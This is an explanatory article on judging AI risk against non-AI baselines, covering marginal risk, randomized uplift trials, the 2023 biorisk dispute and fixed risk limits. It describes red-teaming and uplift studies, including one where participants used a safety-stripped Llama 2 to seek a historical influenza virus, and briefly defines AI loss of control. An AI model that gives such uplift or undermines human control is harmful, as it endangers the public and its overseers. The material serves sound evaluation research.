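# Measuring AI safety and reliability against non-AI baselines

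## What it means to compare AI with a non-AI baseline

Evaluators can compare an AI system's errors and harms with a fixed standard, such as a maximum error rate, or with those of whatever people would have used instead. In the second case, the alternative is called the baseline. A non-AI baseline may be a search engine, a doctor, an older computer program or no help at all. Researchers have used such comparisons to study health chatbots, driverless cars and the risk that AI models might help someone make a biological weapon. Some companies and lawmakers have also written them into their rules.

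Suppose, using invented numbers, that a chatbot that answers questions about symptoms gives wrong advice in 15 of every 100 answers. A reader cannot judge from that figure alone whether the chatbot leaves its users worse off. If they would have searched the web and come away with wrong advice 25 times in 100, the chatbot has reduced their mistakes. If they would have phoned a nurse who errs 5 times in 100, it has added mistakes. Others would have done nothing, which is harmless for a cold but dangerous for a stroke.

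### Absolute risk, marginal risk and the counterfactual

Absolute risk is the total chance or amount of harm. Marginal risk is the harm an AI system adds relative to a stated baseline. If we count each piece of wrong advice as one unit of harm, the chatbot's absolute risk is 15 per 100 answers, while its marginal risk is minus 10 against the web search and plus 10 against the nurse. A system with zero marginal risk can still do a great deal of harm, since a chatbot exactly as bad as the web search would give wrong advice in 25 of every 100 answers.

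In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the research group GovAI, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) draw the same distinction and explain why AI companies tend to assess marginal risk. Catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances, so nobody has good data for estimating their total probability. It is easier to test whether people do better at a worrying task with a model than without it, even when nobody knows how likely anyone is to attempt the task in earnest.

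Every claim about an AI system's marginal effect depends on a counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the system. If a man asks a chatbot about his chest pain, researchers can't observe what would have happened if he hadn't, so they have to estimate it from other people.

### How a randomized trial isolates an effect

If people who use chatbots have different outcomes from people who don't, the chatbot may not be the cause. The users may be younger, healthier or better at judging what they read, and any of these could produce the difference.

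A randomized controlled trial avoids this problem by randomly assigning participants either to a group with access to the AI or to a control group that works without the AI under test. Both groups receive the same task, time and scoring. Because assignment doesn't depend on age, schooling or temperament, the groups are similar on average, even in traits the researchers didn't think to measure. Imbalances remain, but they tend to shrink as the groups grow.

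Let Y(1) be the score a person would get with the AI and Y(0) the score the same person would get without it. The effect on that person is Y(1) − Y(0), but researchers can observe only one of the two scores. The average of this difference over everyone is the average treatment effect. Random assignment makes the control group's average a fair estimate of what the AI group would have scored without AI, so subtracting the control group's average from the AI group's estimates the effect. Suppose 70 of 100 people choose the right course of action with the chatbot, and 60 of 100 do in the control group. The estimated effect is a gain of 10 percentage points, but with groups that small the margin of error is about 13 points either way, so the result is consistent with the chatbot making no difference.

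Some people in the first group will never open the chatbot. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed set of standards for such studies, therefore separates the effect of being offered an AI system from the effect of using it. If half of those offered the chatbot use it, and it helps them by 20 points, the average effect across everyone offered it is 10 points. The smaller number suits a health service deciding whether to make a tool available, while the larger one is more informative about a determined attacker, who would presumably use whatever was available. An average effect near zero can also hide gains for novices and losses for experts.

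Researchers use "uplift" to mean the change in what a person can do when given an AI system, compared with a control group. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) define harmful capability uplift as the increase in a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already allow. They recommend that studies test people with ordinary tools, the AI alone, and people with the AI. Testing the AI alone helps show whether the people using it contributed anything or only passed on its output. The control group should keep its usual search engines and documentation, because removing them would make the AI look more powerful than it is.

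"Uplift" is an awkward term because it suggests improvement, while AI access can also leave performance unchanged or make it worse. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* therefore prefers the neutral term "treatment effect". Organizations also use "uplift" differently. The UK AI Safety Institute applies it to bad actors carrying out harmful tasks, while OpenAI has used it for changes in performance from one model version to the next, without human participants.

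### Control conditions and baselines

*RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 16 researchers experienced in such trials, distinguishes a baseline from a control condition. A control condition is the comparison group within one study, used to identify a causal effect. A baseline is the reference point readers use to interpret the size of an effect and to compare it across studies or over time.

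The relevant baseline can change after a trial has fixed its control condition. In a hypothetical trial, the control group uses a conventional search engine, and a chatbot raises correct answers by 10 points compared with that group. Two years later, most people have a free chatbot on their phones, and an official who must decide about a new model wants to know what it adds to those chatbots. The earlier result is still true of the trial, but the trial did not measure that difference.

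Some authors also use "baseline" for a participant's score before the study begins. That score cannot replace a control group, because people may do better the second time just from practice.

The right baseline depends on the decision at hand. The main candidates are:

- A search engine. In many biosecurity studies the control group may use search engines and websites but no large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots). This is an internet-only control.
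- An expert. Doctors answer the same diagnostic questions as a model, and their measured performance serves as the human baseline.
- An existing tool or procedure. Programmers had autocomplete in their editors before they had GitHub's AI assistant Copilot, so a trial of Copilot may really be measuring its advantage over autocomplete, as one of the researchers interviewed by Paskov and colleagues remarked.
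- Nothing. A person on a waiting list for therapy may have no treatment at all in the meantime, and a therapy chatbot then competes with an empty slot.
- An earlier date. A company compares the risk from its new model with the risk when people had only the tools of 2023.
- Another AI model. A developer compares a new model with its own previous one, or with a competitor's.

The labels "pre-AI" and "post-AI" mark the difference between baselines that exclude modern AI systems and baselines that include the models already available.

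### The dispute of 2023

Baselines became a prominent issue in 2023, in a dispute over biological risk. Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, reported that year that biosecurity experts had spent more than 150 hours trying to get dangerous information out of its models. It concluded that models without safeguards could speed up a bad actor "relative to solely having internet access", and that the effect was probably small but growing fast. The baseline was internet access alone, but Anthropic withheld the data. The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn (2023) reviewed the evidence then in circulation in *Propaganda or Science*, and complained that outsiders could not tell whether the experts had also spent 150 hours looking for the same material online.

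Much of that review's criticism concerned published experiments. In one, by Soice and colleagues, students without graduate training in science questioned several chatbots about pandemics. Policy papers repeatedly cited it as evidence that language models increase the risk of pandemics, although no group of students had tried the same task with a search engine.

In October 2023, some of the same researchers reported a second experiment in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023). They recruited 17 people, ranging from non-experts to graduate students in synthetic biology, to play an openly malicious person trying to obtain a historical influenza virus. Participants had one to three hours with two versions of Llama 2, a model whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) Meta had published. One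 version kept its safety training. Other developers had tuned the second to answer anything, and the researchers had trained it further on virology papers. Participants could also search the web for papers and other material that the chatbots could not supply. The researchers checked the chat logs against a private list of key information. No participant obtained everything needed, though one came very close.

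The study compared two AI models with each other. This comparison can show what safety training holds back, but not how much the participants would have found anyway, because no group worked without a model.

1a3orn called the missing comparison a "just google it" baseline and said that any claim of this kind needs evidence of two things. The first is that the model provides information people cannot easily get by other means. The second is that lack of information is what stops would-be attackers, because if nearly all of the difficulty lies in materials and laboratory work, even a perfect tutor removes very little of it.

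Gopal and colleagues answer the first objection in their discussion section. They argue that a language model explains hard subjects to non-experts, saves them from combing through many web pages and lets them see quickly whether a plan is feasible, and that this ease changes what people attempt. They do not claim that models supply facts people couldn't get otherwise. Their argument also rests mostly on future, more capable models. 1a3orn objected that the experiment hardly bore on a conclusion about future models. 1a3orn also argued that if web search had arrived only in 2020, someone could have written the same paragraph with "Google search" in place of "LLMs", and few readers would have concluded that search ought to be illegal.

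The critic was right about what the study could establish about the models of 2023. The parody is a reason to oppose a ban, but it doesn't show whether search engines made some harmful projects easier. Gopal and colleagues reply that a model saves time and effort compared with searching. That is a claim about marginal risk, and a control group can test it. Researchers would give half of the participants only a search engine and the other half a model as well, then measure how long each half takes and how much it gets right.

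Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned the complaint into a general framework for judging misuse risk. Its six steps are to identify the threat, describe the existing risk, describe the existing defenses, show evidence of marginal risk, consider how easily society could defend itself against the new risk, and state the uncertainties. They applied it to seven earlier studies of different kinds of misuse and found six of them incomplete. The influenza study identified the threat clearly and partly described existing defenses, but it lacked the other four elements. According to the paper, a study with such gaps does not on its own demonstrate an increase in risk, though the gaps do not make it flawed.

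Their explanation of the dispute is persuasive. One side observed that language models can produce accurate information about dangerous pathogens, and the other observed that the same information is on the internet. Both observations are true, so the argument can continue indefinitely if people don't state the baseline. By the time their paper appeared in February 2024, the research organization RAND and OpenAI had each reported experiments that compared participants using a language model with participants limited to the internet.

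### What each kind of evidence can show

Controlled trials are one source of evidence, but benchmarks are the cheapest. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions that a model answers by itself. When experts take the same test, the comparison shows how well the model performs relative to them on that material. An ordinary person using the model may still not perform like an expert, because they may ask a poor question or disbelieve a good answer.

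Red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful output, is a good way to discover the worst that a system will produce. Vaccaro and colleagues object that the exercise usually ends as soon as the harmful text appears, and that the reports rarely record what a motivated person could have done with a web search. They see a similar gap in studies where experts rate a model's answers. Google, for example, had specialists judge responses to 50 adversarial questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The specialists only rated the answers, so the study could not show what anyone could do with them.

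A randomized trial can show that access to AI caused a change, but only for the participants, task and model version it studied. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* offers a useful test of any broader claim, which should fit into one sentence that names the population, the kind of AI access, the size and uncertainty of the change, the comparison and the period. Biosecurity trials have a further limit because researchers cannot ask people to build a weapon. They set safe substitute tasks instead, and the results are only as informative as those tasks. Health care trials can come closer to the outcome that matters by checking whether patients get better.

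Records from deployed systems cover real use on a scale that few trials could match, and can capture events too rare for a trial to catch. But users are not randomly assigned, so analysts have to construct the comparison afterwards. For example, if driverless cars stay in the garage when it snows and human drivers do not, analysts must compare the cars with humans driving on similar roads in similar conditions before they credit the software for a lower crash rate per mile.

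## Should AI be judged by comparison or against a fixed standard?

The main reason to judge AI by comparison is that when a regulator keeps an AI system off the market, people use an alternative that also makes mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a health ministry allows a triage tool in emergency departments only if it misses no more than 2% of heart attacks. The best available tool misses 3%, and the nurses who do the job now miss 6%. The limit excludes the tool, so the nurses miss 30 more of every 1,000 heart attacks than the tool would have. If the nurses missed only 1%, the same limit would allow a tool that misses twice as many as they do.

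### The case for comparison

Comparison can also show where society could stop a harm. Kapoor and colleagues based their six-step framework on threat modeling, which computer security specialists use to work out who might attack a system and how. They wrote it for open models, whose weights anyone can download, and the baseline can be either closed models or older technology. An analyst works through these steps:

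1. Identify the threat. This means naming the misuse, how someone would carry it out and who that someone is, since a lone hacker and a state have different methods and resources.
2. Describe the existing risk, meaning how much of this misuse goes on without open models.
3. Describe the existing defenses, such as spam filters or laws against distributing abusive images.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. A model that repeats what is on Wikipedia adds little, and a scam email written by AI still has to get past the filters that catch emails written by people.
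5. Ask how easily society could defend itself against whatever is new. Defenders may be able to use the same models.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, for example about how fast models will improve.

The seven earlier studies they examined covered targeted email scams, cyberattacks, disinformation, biological weapons, voice-cloning scams, sexual images made without consent, and child sexual abuse material. Most did not clearly assess marginal risk.

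The paper then worked through two cases, which show that a comparison can count against an AI system as well as in its favor. In early 2024, it rated the marginal risk of open models for hacking as low, because hackers had long used automated tools to find flaws in software and defenders could use them too. It rated the marginal risk for sexual images made without consent as considerable. People had been faking such images in Photoshop for years, but open models let non-experts make them of specific people, and nobody can recall the models because they can run on a phone.

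The verdict on software flaws depended on defenders keeping better access to the best tools and on the balance between attack and defense not shifting dramatically. That verdict may not have lasted. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, December 2025) described cyberattacks in general as a field where AI was already increasing risk.

Vaccaro and colleagues use the same reasoning when they object to red-teaming without a counterfactual, which does not measure how much harm the AI adds. Companies' own promises depend on that measurement. OpenAI, for instance, has committed to tracking whether its models give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating biological threats, and a collection of alarming transcripts cannot show whether they do.

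Judging AI by comparison requires well-designed studies, however. Vaccaro and colleagues found that existing studies by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta suffered from small samples, missing control groups and inconsistent methods. Finding no difference in a small study does not show that a model is safe. Vaccaro and colleagues want studies large enough to have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter, because overlooking a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm.

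### A comparative rule in transport

Transport regulators used a comparative rule long before the debate about AI. Under GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", a new system must be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. French law has a similar rule called GAME, "globally at least equivalent". A 2017 decree applies GAME to metros, trams and similar systems, covering passengers, staff and third parties.

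STRMTG, the French state agency responsible for these systems, explains the rule in *Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022), which combines comparison with other rules. Binding technical regulations apply first, regardless of the comparison's result. The required level of safety rises as engineering standards improve. Builders cannot offset a greater risk of collective accidents, such as derailments and fires, with a lower risk of individual ones, such as a tram hitting a pedestrian. If an innovation has no comparable predecessor, builders can analyze its risks explicitly and show that it meets a preset target.

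STRMTG also doesn't let builders count the safety benefit of passengers switching from cars. If driving is more dangerous than taking any tram, a new line could save lives even if it were less safe than other trams. The agency argues that counting those lives would inevitably make future systems less safe, so it deliberately avoids a full comparison with what would happen without the line. More people could die if the stricter requirements stop a line from being built, but builders can't use the dangers of driving to justify a badly designed tram.

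*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) cites GAMAB as a precedent for using marginal risk in AI. The resemblance is fairly loose, because a French builder who relies on a reference system needs the state to accept that system, while AI developers have used widely differing baselines.

### The case for fixed limits

Many dangerous industries instead limit the total risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives examples. In US aviation, failures that would prevent safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours, which Murray and colleagues convert to once in 114,155 aircraft-years. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between two such limits, a common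 rule is that risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable", which means the operator must keep reducing it until the cost of further reduction is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

A company that commits to a risk limit in advance can't look at its results and then decide they are acceptable. But the limit also gives it a reason to produce low risk estimates, and Koessler and colleagues consider estimates of AI risk highly unreliable. They therefore recommend using risk limits mainly to help set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards.

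Marginal risk measures the harm a model adds, so comparison can account for the moral objection that existing harm does not justify more. If fraudsters already steal billions, for example, the marginal risk of a tool that helps them steal more includes the additional theft. Comparison becomes misleading when people ignore small increases and let the baseline move. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends comparing models with standard tools such as web search, but warns of a slippery slope on which people accept progressively more dangerous models. If each of ten models adds 5% to the harm and its developer compares it only with the one before, every release looks minor, yet the total harm rises by 63%.

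Keeping the baseline at a fixed date prevents this, and it also helps when AI itself has made the baseline worse. *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access* (Mitra, Cramer and Gurevich, 2024) describes how cheap AI-generated text pollutes the web and how AI summaries may weaken people's habit of checking sources. If web search gets worse for these reasons, a new chatbot will compare well with it partly because earlier AI systems damaged it.

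Some harms have no non-AI baseline. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) defines loss of control as a scenario in which advanced AI systems come to operate outside human control with no clear way to regain it. People might cede control passively, or the systems might actively undermine it. Search engines have never done this, so they provide no rate for comparison. Kapoor and colleagues explicitly leave out AI takeover, which they call speculative, and they acknowledge that their framework does not account for risks nobody has yet thought of.

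A defender of comparison can correctly reply that the baseline is zero, but marginal and absolute risk are then equal, and somebody still has to decide how much risk to tolerate. Using another AI system as the baseline would be worse. Williams and colleagues point out that if one model carries a 1% chance of a loss-of-control event, two such models could double the probability, so the first model's risk doesn't justify accepting the second's. The remaining option is the kind of explicit risk analysis that French tram builders can use for innovations. *The Singapore Consensus* suggests trying to estimate how likely each of the most promising control methods is to succeed. It also reports that experts disagree about how likely loss of control is, so any limit would have to allow for very uncertain estimates.

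A different objection concerns what a provider owes its users. A therapy chatbot for people who would otherwise have no therapist may help most of them and still mishandle a suicidal user in a way that no competent therapist would. We don't usually let professionals excuse such a failure by saying that the person had no better option. Even a doctor who works for free is generally expected to show ordinary professional skill, including toward patients who could never have paid for anyone else. Patients rely on people who present themselves as doctors, and may stop looking for other help.

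The argument against a strict professional standard is that it can leave the people it is meant to protect with no help. This is a serious drawback, and the law sometimes allows for it. Many jurisdictions, for example, shield bystanders who give emergency aid from ordinary negligence claims. A company selling subscriptions has a weaker claim to such leniency than a bystander does. Its claim would be stronger if it offered something more modest than therapy, said so plainly and referred emergencies to people.

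Negligence law uses both standards. Courts ask whether the defendant took reasonable care, which does not normally depend on how bad the claimant's alternatives were. They also make a counterfactual comparison, asking whether the claimant would have suffered the harm anyway. This second test has exceptions. Williams and colleagues imagine a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, when exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each company can truthfully say that its own precautions would not have saved him, yet courts in some jurisdictions would hold each of them liable.

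An AI system that makes fewer errors than people do can still harm some people who would otherwise have been unharmed. Suppose doctors misdiagnose 20 of 1,000 patients and an AI system misdiagnoses 12 of the same 1,000, with only 3 patients misdiagnosed by both. Using the AI would spare 17 patients a misdiagnosis but misdiagnose 9 whom the doctors would have diagnosed correctly. Most safety measures have a similar effect. Seat belts, for example, occasionally injure their wearers. If nobody can tell in advance who the 9 will be, every patient has reason to prefer the AI, because it lowers their chance of a misdiagnosis from 2% to 1.2%. But if all 9 speak a minority language, speakers of that language may be worse off than before.

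Evaluators can compare results group by group to see whether a system that lowers average harm increases it for some groups. Whether that trade is acceptable is a question of fairness, which evaluators cannot settle by looking at the average alone. Fixed limits can also account for fairness. Koessler and colleagues note that US oil and gas facilities must meet stricter limits for vulnerable groups in places such as schools, hospitals and prisons.

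The last objection is that an AI system used at scale can have the same average failure rate as what it replaces and still be far more dangerous, because it can fail everywhere at once. Suppose each of 1,000 hospitals has its own triage procedure, which breaks down independently on one day in 1,000. On an average day, one hospital is in trouble and its neighbors can take the patients. Now suppose all the hospitals share an AI system that breaks down just as often. Nearly three years may go by without a problem, but then all 1,000 hospitals fail on the same day and there is nowhere left to send the patients. Kapoor and colleagues raise the same concern about many products built on one model, and recall Meltdown and Spectre, two attacks that created massive security risks because so many computers depended on similar processors.

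People also share mistakes, since doctors, for example, learn from the same textbooks. A company may be able to correct software in every hospital overnight, while a bad medical habit can take years to disappear. A comparison can include all of this if it covers the worst days as well as the average one. Harms that build up slowly are harder to include. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) argues that individually acceptable answers could do severe harm through repetition and feedback over time, which scoring one answer at a time would miss. Its scenario illustrates the risk but isn't evidence that this is happening.

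### How much safer people want machines to be

Surveys suggest that many people would judge AI by comparison with humans but expect it to do better. According to Claims Journal's *Survey* (2018), the public would accept self-driving vehicles only if they were about four to five times as safe as human-driven ones, which means 75 to 80% less risk.

The newest figures come from a 2025 Swedish survey on medical AI. For *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI*, Arvidsson, Widén and colleagues (2026) sent a questionnaire to 500 physicians and 500 other adults. It described three tasks: sorting patients with chest pain, sorting patients with sore throats, and spotting heart attacks on an electrocardiogram. For each, it stated how well humans perform and asked how many cases an AI system should be allowed to miss or refer unnecessarily. Both groups demanded better accuracy than the human benchmark on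 all three tasks. University of Gothenburg's *AI must outperform physicians* adds that many members of the public wanted no missed cases of chest pain, while physicians accepted a small margin of error. Only 45% of the physicians (roughly 225) and 31% of the public (roughly 155) replied, and they may have had stronger views than those who did not.

Participants in a US survey were slightly more lenient. They preferred AI that performed at or above the level of medical specialists, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *Survey Finds Patients More Likely to Trust Medical AI When Clinicians Still* (2026). Accuracy was not their only concern, since having a clinician present made them 18.4% more likely to choose an AI-assisted visit.

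How safe people require a machine to be is separate from how safe they believe it is. YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026), a May poll of 1,112 US adult citizens, found that 65% thought a car driven by an average person was currently safer to ride in, while 7% chose a driverless car. When asked to compare a driverless car with one they drove themselves, 72% chose their own driving and 8% chose the driverless car. A company that met a demand for cars four times as safe as human drivers would still have to persuade most of these people that it had.

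*Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) reviews earlier research that may explain part of the resistance to automated vehicles. Most respondents rate their own driving as above average, so they are not impressed by a promise to beat the average driver. If a minority of drunk or reckless drivers causes a large share of crashes, most drivers really are safer than the mean, and a careful driver would take on extra risk in a car that only matched the mean. The same review cites a study in which pedestrians and cyclists, who are more exposed to other people's driving errors, viewed automated vehicles more favorably than regular drivers did.

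These are reasons to want a margin, but waiting for one can lead to more deaths. In a country where human drivers kill 1,000 people a year, replacing all of them with cars twice as safe would save 500 lives a year. If the public held out for cars four times as safe, 500 more people would die each year of the wait. Surveys are useful for predicting what risks people will tolerate, but they are weak evidence about where a regulator should set the limit, especially if respondents weren't told how many people would die during the wait.

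### Which standard suits which decision

Developers and regulators need both a comparison and a fixed standard to judge the release of a model that could contribute to a catastrophe, and Murray and colleagues show how to connect the two. Their method estimates the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance of success and the damage per success, first with little or no AI and then with it. In an invented example, if attackers make 200 attempts a year, 5% succeed and each success does $1 million of damage, the total is $10 million a year. If an AI model raises the attempts to 300 and the success rate to 8%, the total rises to $24 million. That is $14 million more than the baseline, and it exceeds a fixed limit of, say, $20 million.

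If the damage had already been $24 million without AI, a limit on total damage would block every model, including one that reduced the damage. A limit on the increase makes more sense in that case. For loss of control, the limit has to apply to the total. A release decision also has to consider benefits, which Kapoor and colleagues say their framework does not weigh against risks.

Choosing safeguards mostly involves comparison. The developer tests the same model with and without a filter to see how much harm the filter prevents and how many legitimate requests it blocks, and keeps adding protection until the next measure's burden would far outweigh its benefit. Dropping a safeguard because a competitor doesn't have it is a much more doubtful use of comparison.

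For liability, a standard of reasonable care should determine whether the provider was at fault. How much of the harm it has to pay for should usually depend on what would have happened otherwise. Williams and colleagues add that a company that recognizes a risk, installs a safeguard and later weakens it will struggle to argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

Someone deciding whether to use a chatbot needs to know how it compares with their own alternatives. A trial showing that it beats a web search is useful to a parent who can't reach anyone about a feverish child at night, but much less useful to one who could call a nurse.

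## How the choice of baseline and measure changes the result

Two people can read the same trial and disagree about whether an AI system's effect is large, because they compare the rates in different ways. Let p₁ be the share of people with the AI who reach some outcome, and p₀ the share of people without it who do. The two usual measures are:

Risk ratio = p₁ / p₀

Risk difference = p₁ − p₀

Suppose access to an AI model raises the share of people who complete one harmful task from 0.1% to 0.5%, and the share who complete another from 40% to 48%. The first task looks far more worrying by risk ratio (5 versus 1.2), but the second looks worse by risk difference (8 percentage points versus 0.4). If 1,000 people attempt each task, the AI adds 4 successes on the first and 80 on the second.

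Koessler and colleagues recommend stating increases in absolute terms because the same percentage increase can represent very different amounts of harm. They point out that a 5% rise in heart attack deaths would be much worse than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths. In a country with 100,000 heart attack deaths and one shark attack death a year, the first rise would mean 5,000 more deaths a year, and the second would mean one more every twenty years.

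Ratios also depend on whether the analyst counts correct answers or errors. A chatbot that raises correct answers from 90% to 95% multiplies accuracy by about 1.06 but halves the error rate. The difference is 5 percentage points for both measures.

A ratio can be a better guide than a difference when someone applies a result in a new place. If a tool cuts missed diagnoses from 10% to 8% in one hospital, a sensible first guess is that it would cut them from 2% to 1.6% in another. Subtracting the same 2 points would imply that the second hospital would miss none. If researchers publish the rates both with and without the tool, readers can calculate whichever measure they need.

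Neither the ratio nor the difference between two risks includes how bad the outcome is. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about human-caused epidemics that kill 100,000 people. The median expert put the annual risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained several capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. That is a fivefold increase, or 1.2 percentage points. At 100,000 deaths per epidemic, it comes to 1,200 more expected deaths a year.

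### The uplift ratio and the three-group design

Vaccaro and colleagues propose a ratio as the main measure of harmful capability uplift:

U = HAI / H

U is HAI, the performance of people with the AI, divided by H, the performance of people without it. A value of 1 means that the AI made no difference, and a value of 5 means that people did five times as well with it. Its proponents argue that because U has no units, it allows comparisons between tasks scored in different ways, including on subjective scales of quality.

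The ratio U is meaningful only if a score of zero means zero ability. Suppose graders score plans from 1 to 10 and the average rises from 2 to 4, so U is 2. If they had numbered the same ten grades from 0 to 9, the averages would have been 1 and 3, and U would have been 3.

When a score has a maximum, the baseline also limits how large U can be. If people without AI score 40%, U cannot exceed 2.5 even if everyone with the AI gets a perfect score. Vaccaro and colleagues give U ≥ 5 as an example of the smallest effect that might matter for safety, but no model could reach that level on a task where the control group scores more than 20%.

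When nobody can do the task unaided, H is zero and U is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a "novel-capability flag", which calls for the highest level of scrutiny because the AI has turned someone previously incapable into a threat. The flag is useful, but it doesn't show the size of the change. It applies equally to a rise from zero to 1 success in 1,000 attempts and a rise from zero to 900. A zero may also be due to chance. If none of 10 people in a control group succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 26%.

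The three groups they recommend (people alone, the AI alone, and people with the AI) make a second ratio possible:

S = HAI / max(H, AI)

This synergy ratio, S, compares people using the AI with whichever does better alone, the people or the AI. If people score 30 points alone, the AI scores 80 alone, and people with the AI score 60, then U is 2 and S is 0.75. The AI has doubled people's performance, but they would have done better to submit its work unchanged. This is a warning for evaluators, because a more practiced or more trusting user might score the full 80. If people with the AI had scored 90, S would have been above 1, meaning that they had added something to the AI's work. Evaluators could not distinguish these cases without an AI-only group. The design suits written tasks best, since a language model without a robot cannot do laboratory work by itself.

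U can also vary between studies of the same model. Vaccaro and colleagues collected published results that include two Anthropic studies in which participants drafted plans for acquiring bioweapons. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a U of 2.1 in one and 1.5 in the other, and only the first result was statistically significant. A safety rule with a limit of 2 would have treated the model differently depending on which study the company ran.

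### When users have different alternatives

Users of the same product would rarely all have done the same thing without it. In a hypothetical example, users of a health chatbot make the wrong decision 12% of the time. The table gives the error rate for each alternative to the chatbot and the share of users in two imaginary towns who would have chosen it.

| Alternative | Wrong decisions | Chatbot compared with it | Share in Town A | Share in Town B |
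|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search the web | 15% | −3 points | 60% | 20% |
| See a doctor | 5% | +7 points | 10% | 70% |
| Do nothing | 30% | −18 points | 30% | 10% |

The baseline for each town is the average of the error rates, weighted by the shares:

Town A: 0.6 × 15% + 0.1 × 5% + 0.3 × 30% = 18.5%

Town B: 0.2 × 15% + 0.7 × 5% + 0.1 × 30% = 9.5%

The same chatbot prevents 65 wrong decisions per 1,000 users in Town A and adds 25 in Town B. Even in Town A, it hurts the people who would have seen a doctor. They make 7 more wrong decisions per 1,000 users overall, while everyone else makes 72 fewer. The developer could improve the result in both towns, without making the model more accurate, by having the chatbot send people to a doctor whenever they can see one.

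The calculation assumes that the chatbot errs equally often for everyone. But people who would otherwise have seen a doctor may have more complicated problems, and the chatbot may make more errors on those than it does on average. Researchers would need its error rate for each group of users and the share of users in each group. They would probably have to get the shares by asking people what they would have done without the chatbot, and people may not know.

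*MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a framework for comparing an AI system with the process it replaces, recommends reporting a separate difference for each declared baseline, such as people working alone, the previous system or no system. The third column of the table gives these separate differences, which are more useful than a single average because anyone who knows the local shares can work out the result for their own town.

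Chen and colleagues suggest a framework for cases where nobody can say which decisions were wrong. In bail hearings, for example, nobody learns what a detained defendant would have done if released. The framework compares what evaluators can observe, such as whether a system gives the same answer when someone rewords the question. One system counts as better only if it is no worse on any chosen dimension and better on at least one. Otherwise, the two are treated as incomparable. These checks are easy to run and can expose an erratic system, but they can miss one that is wrong in the same way every time. For instance, showing that an AI reviewer of grant applications agrees with the human reviewers would not be enough if all of them undervalue the same good applicants.

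### Wrong answers and wrong decisions

An evaluator who counts wrong answers can reach the opposite conclusion from one who counts wrong decisions. Consider 1,000 people in Town A, assuming for now that everyone acts on the answer they get. Without the chatbot, 700 of them search the web or see a doctor, and 95 get a wrong answer. The other 300 get no answer, and 90 of them decide wrongly by doing nothing, which brings the total to 185 wrong decisions. With the chatbot, all 1,000 get an answer, and 120 of the answers are wrong. The chatbot therefore increases wrong answers by 25 but reduces wrong decisions by 65.

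People don't always act on what they read, however. Suppose 8% of the chatbot's answers are wrong and users act on three quarters of those, while they misread or ignore about 6.5% of the correct ones. They still make the wrong decision 12% of the time, but half of those mistakes follow a correct answer. Those mistakes would remain even if the model were perfectly accurate, and clearer wording might help more.

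People also ask more questions when a chatbot is free. If each of the 1,000 people asks three questions about the same problem, they may receive 360 wrong answers instead of 120, but they still make only 1,000 decisions. Whether those decisions are better or worse depends on whether the later answers correct the earlier ones.

The extra questions can also create new decisions. Suppose the chatbot prompts people in Town A to look into another 1,000 minor worries they would otherwise have ignored, and ignoring them would have been a mistake only 5% of the time. With the chatbot, people decide wrongly in 12% of these cases. That adds 70 wrong decisions, more than the 65 the chatbot prevented among the original 1,000 problems. An evaluator who studied only the original problems would have called the chatbot a success. That could still be right if the new mistakes are unnecessary appointments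 and the old ones were untreated strokes, so the evaluator also has to weigh severity.

### From uplift to expected harm

For deliberate misuse, expected harm also depends on how many people try. Murray and colleagues write it as a product of four factors:

Expected yearly harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

They first choose scenarios. In cybersecurity, they combine types of attacker, target and attack into 560 possible scenarios and keep a few that are plausible and representative. They then break each scenario into its factors and split the chance of success into a chance for each stage an attacker must complete. If every stage is necessary, the overall chance is the product of the chances at each stage, given success at the one before.

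When every stage of an attack must succeed, small gains at each stage can multiply into a large one. An attack with five stages that each succeed half the time works in about 3% of attempts. If AI raises each stage to 60%, the attack works in about 8%, two and a half times as often. But if one stage is practically impossible and AI doesn't help with it, improving the other four barely raises the attack's chance of success. An experiment that measures uplift on one stage is therefore weak evidence about the whole attack until someone estimates the other stages.

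The third step is to estimate every factor for attackers with little or no AI, using past incidents, statistics and expert review. Murray and colleagues tested one reviewer by planting three false probabilities among the twelve they sent him, and he objected to all three. Next they choose indicators of what an AI model can do, mainly benchmarks. They then ask experts what each factor would be if a given benchmark task were the hardest the model could solve. Experts give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. They discuss their answers and estimate again.

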